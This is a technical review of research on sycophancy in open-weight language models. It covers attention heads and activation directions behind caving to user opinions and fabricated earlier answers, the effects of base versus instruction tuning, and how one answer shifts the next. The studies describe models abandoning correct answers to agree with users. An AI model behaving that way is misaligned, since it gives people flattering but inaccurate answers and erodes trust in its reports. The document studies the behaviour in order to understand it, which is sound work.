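Each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B can vary its output in up to 128 dimensions, so it isn't limited to a single direction. What it adds to the residual stream depends on the information at the tokens it attends to. Suppose one cue changes a head's output by (2, 0) and another changes it by (0, 2), so the changes have a cosine of 0. Restoring the head's normal output undoes both changes, while steering along (1, 0) affects only the first.

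In April 2026, Pandey, in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), reported a case of this kind. Pandey ranked the heads of twelve models by how much their average output at the last prompt token changes between two sets of prompts:

importance = ‖mean output in set 1 − mean output in set 2‖

Because the formula keeps only the length of the change, two tasks can have the same top heads even if those heads change in unrelated directions.

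For factual sycophancy, Pandey compared users who believed a wrong answer with users who believed the right one. A second comparison contrasted false and true statements. Each used 200 pairs of prompts with different content, and the two comparisons shared 40% to 87% of their top heads. For opinions, Pandey used 300 pairs of prompts that contrasted agreement and disagreement with claims on contested questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, far more heads ranked at the top for all three comparisons than chance would predict. But the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the factual ones, with cosines between −0.14 and 0.14.

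For four of these models, the table shows how many of the top heads all three comparisons shared. The last column shows the change in how often each model agreed with contested claims, over 200 prompts, when Pandey set those heads' outputs to zero.

| Model | Shared heads | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 of 15 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 of 34 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 of 72 | +3.5 |
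| Llama-3.3-70B | 29 of 72 | −6.5 |

The effects are small and go in different directions, and only the last is clearly different from zero. Qwen had agreed with every claim beforehand, so its rate could only have fallen. Pandey therefore doesn't claim that these heads play a consistent role in agreement on opinions. The overlap is also weaker than Pandey's reported 51 to 1,755 times chance suggests. Chance would give less than a tenth of a head, so the 4 shared heads in Gemma already amount to 51 times chance. In the same model, factual sycophancy shared 5 of its 15 top heads with a question-answering task that didn't involve judging whether anything was correct. Some heads may produce large changes for almost any pair of prompts.

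The near-zero cosines are hard to interpret too. One direction separates wrong beliefs from right ones, and the other separates agreement from disagreement, so there was little reason to expect them to align. The cosines also compare directions in the residual stream as a whole, so they don't show that each shared head writes in perpendicular directions.

Chen and colleagues object that Pandey's comparison mainly captures whether the user's opinion is true, because both sets of prompts contain an opinion and its effect largely cancels in the subtraction. The results of switching off heads support this objection. Models give in to users less often without the opinion heads. Without the heads that Pandey found for false statements and factual sycophancy, Gemma-2-2B agreed with wrong users 81% of the time instead of 28%, as one would expect if those heads help the model detect errors. In Qwen3-8B,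 however, agreement fell by 61 percentage points, so the role of these heads varies between models.

Pandey's study therefore shows that heads can rank highly for several tasks whose directions differ, but it doesn't show that a user's opinion works this way. The opinion heads in Llama are a better place to look for evidence of that. If they supply a reference to an option, the reference could take a different form for "the option this user prefers" than for "the option I gave before", and retrieval heads might act on both. The user's preference and the model's earlier answer would then share heads at both stages and still produce different directions.

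The best layers in which to test this are probably 12 to 16, where the last token already carries the opinion but not yet the answer. In July, Gupta and colleagues found that Llama's bias directions separated caving from resisting most clearly at layer 17, where answer retrieval begins. A direction from that layer may largely reflect the answer the model is about to give. A cosine between the suggested-answer and earlier-answer directions in layers 12 to 16 would be better evidence of how the model represents the two cues than the overall figure of −0.25.

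## The same attention heads behind four kinds of cue

Chen and colleagues traced the effect of a user's opinion to a few attention heads, but they did not test a fabricated earlier answer. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested four cues: a user's opinion, a fabricated earlier answer, trivial facts about an option (Distractor Fact) and wrongly labelled examples (Wrong Few-Shot). In most of the models they patched, a handful of heads accounted for much of the effect of all four. This seems to conflict with their July finding that the biases have separate directions. They also changed their view of where the biases come from. In July they pointed to the tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant as the source, but in October they found that the heads were in place before that tuning.

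### Readers and writers

The researchers start from caved answers and patch one attention head at a time at the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B they do this for every head in layers 10 to 22. They rank the heads by how many answers patching each one recovers, then patch the top eight together on more caved answers.

They also label some heads by where those heads attend from the last token. On most prompts, a *reader* attends most strongly to the letter of the cued option. Patching a *writer* recovers many answers, but a writer usually attends most strongly to other tokens. In the Moon question with a cue for D, a reader would attend mainly to a "D" in the prompt.

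There is little evidence that readers pick up the cued letter and writers pass it on to the answer, as their names suggest. A cued letter such as D also appears among the options and usually in the instruction, so a head may attend to it because the model is about to answer D. In two models tested without a cue, the readers attended most to a given wrong letter on 22% to 47% of the questions that the model answered with that letter, and on only 4% of those it answered correctly.

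The readers listed for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and two of the three listed for Llama, also recover almost nothing when patched on their own. Gupta and colleagues tested the path only in Gemma-2-2B, where patching three readers recovered 17 of 76 answers, but only one when they held the writers at their cued values. But patching three random heads from the same layers recovered 10 answers, and three with the writers held fixed. The writers therefore pass on the influence of many heads, not just the readers. Only one of the readers listed for the three larger models is among its model's top eight heads, so the finding that heads are shared mostly concerns other heads.

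### Eight heads and four cues

The table gives recovery for all four cues together.

| Model | Top 8 heads patched | Top 16 heads patched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads recovered at most 8%. In Gemma-2-2B, seven heads recovered 80% of the caved answers, but that test covered only suggested answers. The effect is more diffuse in Qwen-2.5-14B. The researchers also ranked that model's heads on only two of the four cues, which may have lowered its score.

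The test data partly overlapped with the data used to choose the heads. In Llama, two of every ten test answers were also used to choose the heads. In all four models, the same question could appear with one cue during selection and another in the test.

A figure pooled across all four cues could also obscure a cue that depends on different heads. To check this, the researchers ranked the heads on three cues, then patched the top eight on answers where the model had given in to the fourth.

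| Cue left out of the selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90% | 75% |
| Earlier answer | 98% | 60% |
| Distractor Fact | 81% | 69% |
| Wrong Few-Shot | 93% | 69% |

Random heads recovered 1% to 6% on average. The earlier-answer row is the best evidence that this cue shares heads with the others, because the heads were chosen without using any earlier-answer prompts. In Llama, these heads reversed nearly every error. In Gemma they reversed most, but with at most 40 caved answers per cue, the true figure could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. Gupta and colleagues planned to compare each result with how much heads chosen using all four cues recovered on the same cue, but they did not store that number, so it is unclear how much better heads chosen partly on earlier-answer prompts would do.

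### A shared last step, or more?

The model has to choose an option under all four cues, so the shared heads might just be the ones that make that choice. Llama's strongest writer is head 24 in layer 17. Sun and colleagues found their main decision head at the same position in Llama-3-8B, this model's predecessor, and the strongest heads in the two studies also match in OLMo-2-7B. A decision head copies whichever option it attends to. Replacing its output with its output from the uncued prompt therefore supplies the correct option, which could reverse an error whatever caused it.

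High recovery across cues therefore doesn't show that the model processes the cues in the same way before it selects an option. Chen and colleagues separated the two stages by swapping the letters of two options in a prompt without an opinion, but the October study has no such control. Two of Llama's other writer heads are in layer 15, before answer retrieval begins at layer 17, so the cues may share some processing before retrieval. But Sun and colleagues count both heads among their secondary decision heads, so these too may mainly copy options.

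The results on free-form answers also suggest that many of the shared heads copy options. Gupta and colleagues asked trivia questions without answer choices and added a user's mistaken belief. In Gemma-2-2B, patching the circuit heads recovered 15.6% of 154 caved answers, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama, it recovered four of 56, only one more than the best random set, while patching the writers without the readers recovered ten. When the questions had options but the prompt asked for an option's text instead of its letter, patching the circuit heads recovered 20% in Gemma and 15% in Llama, well above random heads but far below the results for letters.

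The early heads that Chen and colleagues link to a user's opinion carried over better, with eight of Llama's top ten the same in trivia as in multiple choice. The two results are not directly comparable, since one is a count of matching heads and the other is a count of recovered answers. But they are consistent with the idea that earlier heads carry an opinion in any format, while many of the October heads matter mainly when there are options to copy.

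The models don't depend on any one of these heads either. In each of five models, the researchers tested 40 to 50 heads by replacing each head's output with its average. In four models, replacing the best head lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than replacing a random head did. In OLMo-2-7B, replacing the best head lowered caving from 58% to 48%, but accuracy without a cue also fell, from 100% to 83%.

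### How shared heads can go with separate directions

The October patching compares the same question with and without the cue, so it tests what the cue changed in a head. The July directions come from comparing prompts where the model caved with prompts where it resisted. All of these prompts contain the cue, so the directions also reflect differences between the questions.

An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, a shared head affects only the first, and the model caves when that number rises enough. Suggestions raise it most on long questions, and earlier answers raise it most on short ones. The cue doesn't affect the second number, which is higher for long questions. The difference in activations between prompts where the model caved and prompts where it resisted might then be (1, 1) for suggestions and (1, −1) for earlier answers.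 These directions are perpendicular, but restoring the head's normal output would correct both kinds of error.

The same heads could also write different content for each cue, just as a decision head writes different content for each option. But nobody has shown that a head's output changes when the same option comes from a user instead of an apparent earlier reply.

The July directions also cover the whole residual stream in every layer. All of Llama's 1,024 attention heads and its multilayer perceptrons add to that stream, so eight heads could determine the answer and still contribute little to the directions.

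The experiments show that Llama and Gemma-2-9B each share heads between the two cues, while their caving directions for those cues differ. The explanations for this are inferences. Llama has the higher recovery for earlier answers (98%, against Gemma's 60%) but the lower cosine between the two directions (−0.25, against 0.40). This is the opposite of what we would expect if more shared heads meant more similar directions, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

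A direct test would be to run the model on the same questions with and without each cue, subtract the activations without the cue from those with it, and compare the changes between cues. Comparing the changes in each shared head's output would show whether the head writes the same thing for both cues. In the residual stream, the subtraction would remove most of the difference between questions.

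In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) report a similar combination in Gemma-2-9B. Across 948 social situations, they instructed the model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 on, a simple probe identified the type of agreement perfectly from the activations. Yet the three types largely shared their attention heads. Of 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for the other two types, and none mattered selectively for either of those. The parallel is loose because the instructions differed between types, although a probe still reached 96.7% accuracy when only the situations differed.

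### Did tuning create the bias?

In July, Gupta and colleagues ran five *base models* (pretrained models before instruction tuning) on the same prompts as their tuned versions. Four of the base models caved on 0.2% to 4% as many prompts as their tuned versions did. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the base models answered fewer questions correctly and so had fewer chances to cave. The table instead gives caved answers as a share of all prompts on which a model caved or resisted, summed over the seven biases.

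| Model | Base: caved / resisted | Base: share caved | Tuned: share caved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 11 / 3,162 | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma | 62 / 3,925 | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral | 95 / 1,342 | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 | 280 / 3,427 | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen | 5,580 / 4,668 | 54% | 24% |

The difference is still large in four models, but Qwen's base model caves more than its tuned version. Qwen's gap is largest for the earlier-answer cue, where caving falls from 95% in the base model to 28% after tuning. Qwen's developers used earlier tuned models to filter and write some of its pretraining data. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the exception, though they could not test it.

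A base model might represent a bias without acting on it. To test this, the researchers labelled each prompt by whether the tuned model had followed the cue, then ran the base model on the same prompts. They computed a direction from the base model's activations and measured how well it separated the two groups on a held-out question set. As a control, they repeated the procedure on the same questions without the cue, because the groups might simply differ in difficulty.

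In the four base models other than Qwen, the cue raised the AUROC by 0.17 on average for suggested answers but made no difference for earlier answers (−0.02). The researchers concluded that tuning largely shapes the biases, and that only the bias toward explicitly suggested answers is clearly present after pretraining alone.

### Why chat format misled the comparison

The July prompts used the tuned models' chat format, in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Base models have had little or no training on this format. In October, Gupta and colleagues also tested the base models on plain text that ended with an answer marker. The table gives caving rates on questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without the cue.

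| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Chat: base | Chat: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, tuning seems to make four models cave more. In plain text, three of the four cave less after tuning, though the drop in Gemma-2-2B is not statistically significant. OLMo-2-7B still caves more after tuning, but the increase is significant only when the researchers read answers from letter scores rather than from generated text. The July claim that base models rarely cave therefore doesn't hold in general. Mistral's July result still needs the same check because the October comparison leaves that model out.

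Gupta and colleagues explain that base models rarely answer correctly in chat format, so they have few chances to cave. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's base model also caved on none of the 40 matched questions it answered correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been accidental. On these test questions, four of the base models were right only 11% to 16% of the time in chat format, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that gave the same letter to every question would sometimes be right, and it would never cave because neither the question nor the cue would affect its answer. If this happened in July, many of the base models' answers counted as "resisted" were not evidence of resistance.

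### A chat template or an answer marker

An independent study suggests that the chat markers themselves do not cause the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 base and tuned models with and without the chat format. Every prompt ended with "Answer:", which was placed at the start of the assistant's reply in the chat version. With "Answer:" in place, the chat format neither created nor removed the models' tendency to follow a suggestion.

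The October formats differed in their chat markers, but the plain-text version also had an answer marker, which base models may need to respond with a letter. Testing chat prompts with and without the answer marker on the October questions would settle this. Either way, both groups find that base models can follow cues before any assistant tuning.

Yao and colleagues also explain why a tuned model can cave less even when the user's suggestion influences it just as much. As with the hints that Guo and colleagues tested, a model switches only if the suggestion's *push* exceeds the correct option's initial *lead* over the suggested one, both measured in log-odds. Tuning roughly doubled the lead in some cases and multiplied it by 20 in others. If a suggestion gives a push of 2 both before and after tuning, but tuning raises the lead from 1 to 5, the base model may cave but the tuned model will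 not.

Their controls also complicate the claim that base models defer to users. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" expresses no opinion, yet it raised the probability of B in every model. In the base models, a user's opinion raised an option's log-odds by only about one unit more than a neutral mention did. Tuning increased this difference to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen and Mistral, but hardly changed it in the models tuned from the Llama base.

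All four October cues draw attention to a wrong option, so some of what they share may come simply from mentioning that option. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B chose the cued option on 71% of questions even when the user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong, compared with 14% without a cue. Patching the shared heads on prompts that only mention an option would show how much of the heads' effect depends on somebody endorsing it.

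### What the base model already contains

Gupta and colleagues tested whether tuning had built cue-following into the weights of the shared heads. They used Tulu-3-8B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama's base model, and copied the base model's query and output weights into three readers and three writers. Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights shape what it adds to the residual stream. The share of cued prompts on which the model gave the wrong cued answer barely changed, from 80% to between 81% and 82%.

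The copied heads still received their inputs from tuned layers, so this result rules out only a change in the heads' own weights. The researchers also copied weights in the opposite direction, putting the tuned multilayer perceptrons of the first two layers into the base model. The model then gave the cued answer on 57% of chat-format prompts, up from 21%. Its accuracy without a cue also rose, from 3% to 22%. Tuning the early layers may therefore matter because it helps the model use the chat format at all, which it has to do before a cue in that format can affect its answer.

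Patching the base model itself gives more direct evidence. Llama's base model caved in chat format, without any further training, when eight ordinary question-and-answer turns came before the question. Patching six of the heads undid 53% of the caved answers that these turns had caused, and patching the three writers alone undid 48%. Patching random sets of heads undid at most 7%. The heads therefore have a causal effect even without assistant tuning, at least when the prompt contains some dialogue. These figures pool all four cues, so they don't show how much the heads contribute to caving under the earlier-answer cue in the base model.

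The chat roles seem to matter as well as the text. The researchers put the same eight exchanges into one user message as question-and-answer pairs. Without a cue, the model answered 41 items correctly in both formats. With the cue, it gave in on 19 of them after the dialogue and on none after the pairs. These items came from only 11 questions, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

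### Two hundred examples without cues

A small amount of training has a stronger effect than a few turns in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama's base model on 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, three models trained this way gave the cued answer on 86% to 94% of prompts. The version of Tulu-3-8B trained on 939,000 examples did so on 80%.

Training on computer code had nearly the same effect, with rates of 81% to 91%. Patching the top eight heads from Llama's tuned version undid 54% to 73% of the new caved answers after training on general examples, and 37% to 58% after training on code. Patching random sets of heads undid at most 4%. Cue-following in chat format can therefore be a by-product of learning to act as an assistant, even when the model isn't rewarded for agreeing with users.

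Without a cue, the models trained on 200 general examples answered 48% to 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the fully trained version. It is also hard to separate learning to answer in chat format from learning to follow cues in it, because a model that can't give a sensible answer can't follow a cue. Training a model to answer questions in chat format, and testing it with the "Answer:" marker before and after that training, would show whether the examples add anything beyond the ability to use the format.

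### What the last training stage adds

Developers tune the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 models in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as sums.

In July, Gupta and colleagues found that caving in OLMo-2 changed most during supervised fine-tuning, rising from 5.3% to 57.7%. That comparison used chat format, so it doesn't separate a greater tendency to cave from a new ability to answer. The October comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning is cleaner because both versions could already answer in that format.

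The measure in October was how much a cue raises the probability of the option it points to. It increased between the two stages in 12 of 13 tests, by 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3, whose weights changed 45 times less in this stage than those of the 8-billion version. The table gives the increases, in percentage points, for the two cues most relevant here.

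| Model | Suggested answer | Earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.6 | 4.9 |

These effects are small, and neither increase in Tulu-3-8B is clearly different from zero. The overall training recipe can matter more. Meta's own assistant was tuned from the same base model as Tulu-3-8B, but cues affect it about 15 points less than they affect the final Tulu model.

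To find out how the last stage strengthens cues, Gupta and colleagues ran the DPO and reinforcement-learning versions on the same prompts and exchanged their attention patterns in six middle layers. Everything else in each version stayed the same. They measured the share of the difference that the exchange moved:

M = (effect after the swap − original effect) / (other version's effect − original effect)

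For example, if a cue raises the wrong option's probability by 40 points in one version and 46 in the other, and the swap raises the first version's increase from 40 to 44, M is 4/6, or 0.67. For suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo-2-7B. So the final stage seems to strengthen the effect of suggestions largely by changing where these layers attend.

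The researchers did not run this swap for the earlier-answer cue. For two other cues, an argument for a wrong option and a misleading pattern in the examples, three of four cases had a measurable difference, and M was between 0.48 and 0.78 in those three. For earlier answers in Tulu-3-8B, the readers' attention to the cued letter fell during the final stage but the cue's effect did not, so stronger attention by the readers can't explain that stage's effect on the cue.

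### Rules set in advance that the results missed

Gupta and colleagues wrote down pass-or-fail rules before many of their tests and list 13 that the results did not meet. Their log has no external timestamps. In the table, DPO and RL are the last two training stages, and "scaling" means multiplying the heads' attention to the cue.

| Test | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention swap, first controls | The six chosen layers move more than twice as much as any control set | Not met in Tulu |
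| Swap on two further cues, first controls | Control sets stay below M = 0.3 | One Tulu set reached 0.47 |
| Swapping only the content that heads move | M below 0.3 | 0.38 and 0.33 in Tulu |
| One fixed shift in the attention queries | M of at least 0.3 | 0.23 and 0.24 in OLMo-2 |
| Scaling in all layers | M of at least 0.6 in all four cases | One case reached 0.51 |
| Scaling in the six layers | At least 0.6 of the effect in all layers | 0.54 in one OLMo-2 case |
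| Scaling at the readers only | M of at least 0.6 | About 0.37 in OLMo-2, none in Tulu |
| Scaling in the base models | The cue's effect rises at every step | It dipped at the last step in OLMo-2 |
| Readers' attention, DPO to RL | A clear rise in both models | No clear rise in Tulu |
| Caving to very strong cues, DPO to RL | A clear change | Caving was already near 100% for two of three wordings |
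| Patching after a user's challenge | At least 50% recovery | 44% in Llama |
| Caving and the correct option's remaining lead in five models tested through an API | Correlation of −0.8 or stronger | −0.58 |
| Reasoning before answering | Caving on intermediate problems falls between arithmetic and knowledge questions | It fell outside that range |

The most important failed control was the one for the attention swap. Some random sets of layers in Tulu moved 63% to 74% of the difference, as much as the chosen six. All of these sets included layer 17, which holds the main writer. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, avoiding the layers of the known heads, and every set moved less than 30% of the difference. This supports the view that the difference lies in the circuit's region of the network, but the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the results,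 and they reused the same questions.

Several of the other misses concern the readers. Changing their attention in Tulu did not move the model's behaviour towards the other version's, even though the researchers adjusted it as precisely as they intended. The evidence that the readers are part of the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the middle layers and the main writer.

### Which questions a model gives in on

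The July and October results conflict less if a model's overall tendency to cave and the particular questions it caves on have different origins. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured the two separately in 741 checkpoints (saved versions) from 30 lineages (models' training paths from pretraining to release). They gave each checkpoint a short moral account and a verdict presented as its own, then had a user push back.

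In most of the lineages, the models already gave in to pressure before assistant tuning, and tuning typically raised or lowered the rate by about 11 percentage points. However, pretraining data can also include instruction-style text. In OLMo-3-7B, the increase in changed verdicts under pressure grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after its developers added such text.

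The pattern of which questions a model gives in on formed after the base model was trained. Huang and Cai tried to predict how strongly a finished model would give in on each question, beyond what its answers without pressure revealed. For six models tuned from shared bases, predicting from the base model removed at most 15% of the remaining error, while predicting from the finished model's own DPO version removed 85% to 98%. Predicting from a model tuned from the same base in a different way removed at most 44%, so even models that share a base give in on different questions.

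The July directions depend on this pattern because they compare questions on which the tuned model caved with questions on which it resisted. A base model could contain the shared heads and readily follow cues, yet be of little use for predicting which questions its tuned version will get wrong. In that case, the weak traces in the July base activations would be poor evidence about whether the mechanism existed before tuning. This is an inference from a different task, which has two possible verdicts instead of lettered options.

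A better test would label prompts by what the base model does. In plain text, Llama's base model caved on about three quarters of the 173 matched questions, so there are examples of both caving and resisting. Directions computed from these two groups would show whether suggested and earlier answers already differ before tuning. Gupta and colleagues have computed directions from a base model's own answers only for Qwen, the one base model that often caved in chat format.

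## How a model's own earlier answer shifts its next one

The earlier-answer cue shows a model an answer it supposedly gave to the current question. An earlier answer can also affect how a model answers a different question. If a model has just answered that chess is a sport, it may become less likely to call chess a hobby, even though nobody asked it to be consistent. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this effect in 22 open-weight models and looked for a direction that carries it.

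Pollsters see something similar in people. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Clinton scored 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore scored 68% first and 60% second. The respondents chose their own first answers, so the poll shows only the effect of question order. With a language model, a researcher can set the first answer and keep everything else the same.

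### Two questions about chess

Armstrong chose 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups, and wrote six yes/no questions for each domain. For chess, the questions are whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, or dangerous. The six questions form 30 ordered pairs for each of the 120 entities, or 3,600 in total.

In the main version, the system prompt tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The user asks "Is chess a sport?", and Armstrong inserts either Yes or No as the model's reply. The user then asks "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The two conversations differ in a single token, so any difference in the computation must come from it.

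The models have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Nineteen are instruction-tuned and three are base models.

*Coupling* measures how far the inserted answer shifts the next one. If ℓ is the log-odds of Yes against No, the coupling of a first question q₁ and a follow-up question q₂ is

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | Yes to q₁) − ℓ(q₂ | No to q₁)

Suppose the model has a 50% probability of calling chess mainly a hobby after an earlier Yes, and a 75% probability after an earlier No. The log-odds are 0 and 1.10, so the coupling is 0 − 1.10 = −1.10. A positive coupling would mean that a Yes makes another Yes more likely.

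A negative coupling is not necessarily a mistake here, because someone who regards chess as a sport has some reason not to call it mainly a hobby. The inserted answer is also evidence of what sort of respondent the model is supposed to play. Coupling can therefore include reasonable inferences, whereas the cues in the earlier experiments gave no real evidence for an answer.

The inserted answer changed the probability of Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, with 71 points and a positive coupling for every pair. That looks like plain repetition, which Kang models as follows. A respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise says Yes with the usual probability p:

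P(Yes after Yes) = r + (1 − r)p

P(Yes after No) = (1 − r)p

The difference is r for every question. An r of about 0.7 would therefore match Qwen3-0.6B's average, but repetition can't produce a negative coupling. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 19% of pairs had a positive coupling. The same model followed a fabricated earlier answer on 73% of the sorted prompts in the July study. It tends to repeat an inserted answer when the question is the same, and to lean away from it when the question is different.

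### The direction an answer leaves behind

To see what the answer changes inside the model, Armstrong compared the residual stream at the inserted token. The *commitment direction* of a question q at layer l is

d(q, l) = h(Yes; q, l) − h(No; q, l)

where h is the residual stream at the answer token. The follow-up question comes later in the text and can't affect this token, so the direction depends on q alone.

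For the chess pair, this gives one direction for "Is chess a sport?" and another for "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong computed the cosine between the two directions in every pair, then tested whether pairs with a higher cosine also had a higher coupling. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly. On entities not used to choose the layer, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3-0.6B to 0.85 in Llama-3.1-70B. It was still 0.27 to 0.68 after Armstrong removed the influence of similar wording and of similar activations before the answer.

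The test used new entities but not new questions. Each run's 600 test pairs contain only 120 different combinations of questions, so there is less evidence that the result would hold for new questions. The cosine is also the same whichever question comes first, so it can't predict any difference between asking about sport first and asking about hobbies first.

### Removing one shared direction

Averaging the directions over many questions gives a single shared direction, g. Armstrong removed its influence with

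h ← h − (h · g − m)g

where m is the average projection on ordinary text. The change applies to both conversations, at every token and throughout a band of layers, so the projection on g no longer differs between Yes and No. If κ′ is the coupling after this change, the share that remains is

S = Σ κκ′ / Σ κ²

with the sums over all test pairs. Suppose two pairs have couplings of 3 and −1, which shrink to 0.3 and −0.5. Then S is (0.9 + 0.5)/10, or 0.14. The second pair has kept half its coupling, but it barely counts because its coupling was small to begin with.

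Across all pairs, at most 15% of the coupling remained in any model. Armstrong also grouped the pairs by how confident the model was in its answer to the follow-up question when that question was asked alone, and the highest share remaining in any group was 17%. Removing a random direction left 75% to 106% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models.

Removing a random direction is again a lenient control, because removing g disturbs a model more. In the instruction-tuned models, activations on ordinary text vary 1.8 to 63 times as much along g as along an average direction. A stricter control would remove an unrelated direction with equally large variation. Still, general damage is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because with g removed, most models gave nearly all the same answers to questions asked on their own.

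There is also good evidence that the direction is shared across topics. For each domain, Armstrong computed g from the other three domains and split each question's own direction into a shared part, which lies along g, and a remainder. Adding the whole direction to the No conversation at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reproduced 41% of the coupling. The shared part alone reproduced 32%, and the remainder 6%. Gemma-2-27B was an exception, with 12% for the shared part and 15% for the remainder.

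The correlation between the cosines and coupling must come from differences between the questions' directions, because if all the directions were identical, every cosine would be 1. Yet the question-specific part of a direction usually carries little of the effect. Perhaps the cosines reflect how the questions relate to each other. For example, a Yes to "Are most politicians honest?" is praise, while a Yes to "Are most politicians overpaid?" is criticism. The effect could still act mainly along g, with the follow-up question determining which way it pushes the answer.

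### Writing and reading

Armstrong distinguishes between writing a direction and reading it. The inserted answer *writes* when it moves the residual stream along g. Later tokens *read* when their attention heads pick up this change and it shifts the next answer. In a simplified form,

κ(q₁, q₂) ≈ w(q₁) × r(q₂)

where w is how far the answer to the first question moves the activation along g, and r is how strongly the follow-up question responds. If "Is chess a sport?" writes 2, and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" has a response of −0.55, the coupling is −1.10, as in the example above. If "Is chess a game?" has a response of 0.4, its coupling with the same first question is 0.8.

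Armstrong measured the response by adding a fixed-size step along g to the No conversation and recording how the next answer changed. This change, the *read gain*, predicted the coupling with a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.95 in 19 of the 20 models tested. The strength of the writing hardly predicted the coupling (−0.14 to 0.29). When Armstrong estimated a follow-up question's read gain from conversations with other first questions, the correlation was still 0.17 to 0.71. Whether a Yes encourages or discourages another Yes therefore depends mostly on the follow-up question.

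The writing is stable in that the same method finds an effective shared direction in every model, although the vectors differ because each model has its own coordinates. The reading varies much more from model to model.

In the three smallest instruction-tuned models and the three base models, patching the outputs of the ten strongest heads from the Yes conversation into the No conversation reproduced 106% to 144% of the coupling. A share above 100% means that other heads have the opposite effect. The share was 41% to 79% in instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28% and 40% in the two largest. Patching ten random heads never reproduced more than 10%.

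Part of this decline may come from patching ten heads in every model. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120, so ten heads are about 1% of the smaller model's heads and 0.2% of the larger one's. Patching the same fraction of heads in each model would be a fairer comparison.

In October, Gupta and colleagues also found that the effect was spread over more heads in their largest patched model. But the two studies don't rank the models the same way.

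| Model | Gupta and colleagues: caved answers recovered with 8 heads | Armstrong: coupling reproduced with 10 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44% | 61% |

Qwen2.5-14B has the most diffuse effect across heads in one study, but a more concentrated effect than Qwen2.5-7B in the other. The figures measure different things, and Gupta and colleagues patched heads only at the last token, while Armstrong patched them at every token after the inserted answer. Still, the mismatch suggests that how concentrated the effect is depends on the task as well as the model's size.

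### When the same answer pushes the other way

Instruction tuning made more questions respond negatively to g. The table shows the three base models with their tuned versions, including a later release of Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions with negative read gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
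| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 96% |

Armstrong ran the base models in chat format, which also made base models hard to judge in the studies of caving. A base model that can't interpret the format well might just repeat the last answer, which would produce the positive couplings in the table. Running the same pairs as plain text would show whether tuning reverses the reading or mainly ends the repetition.

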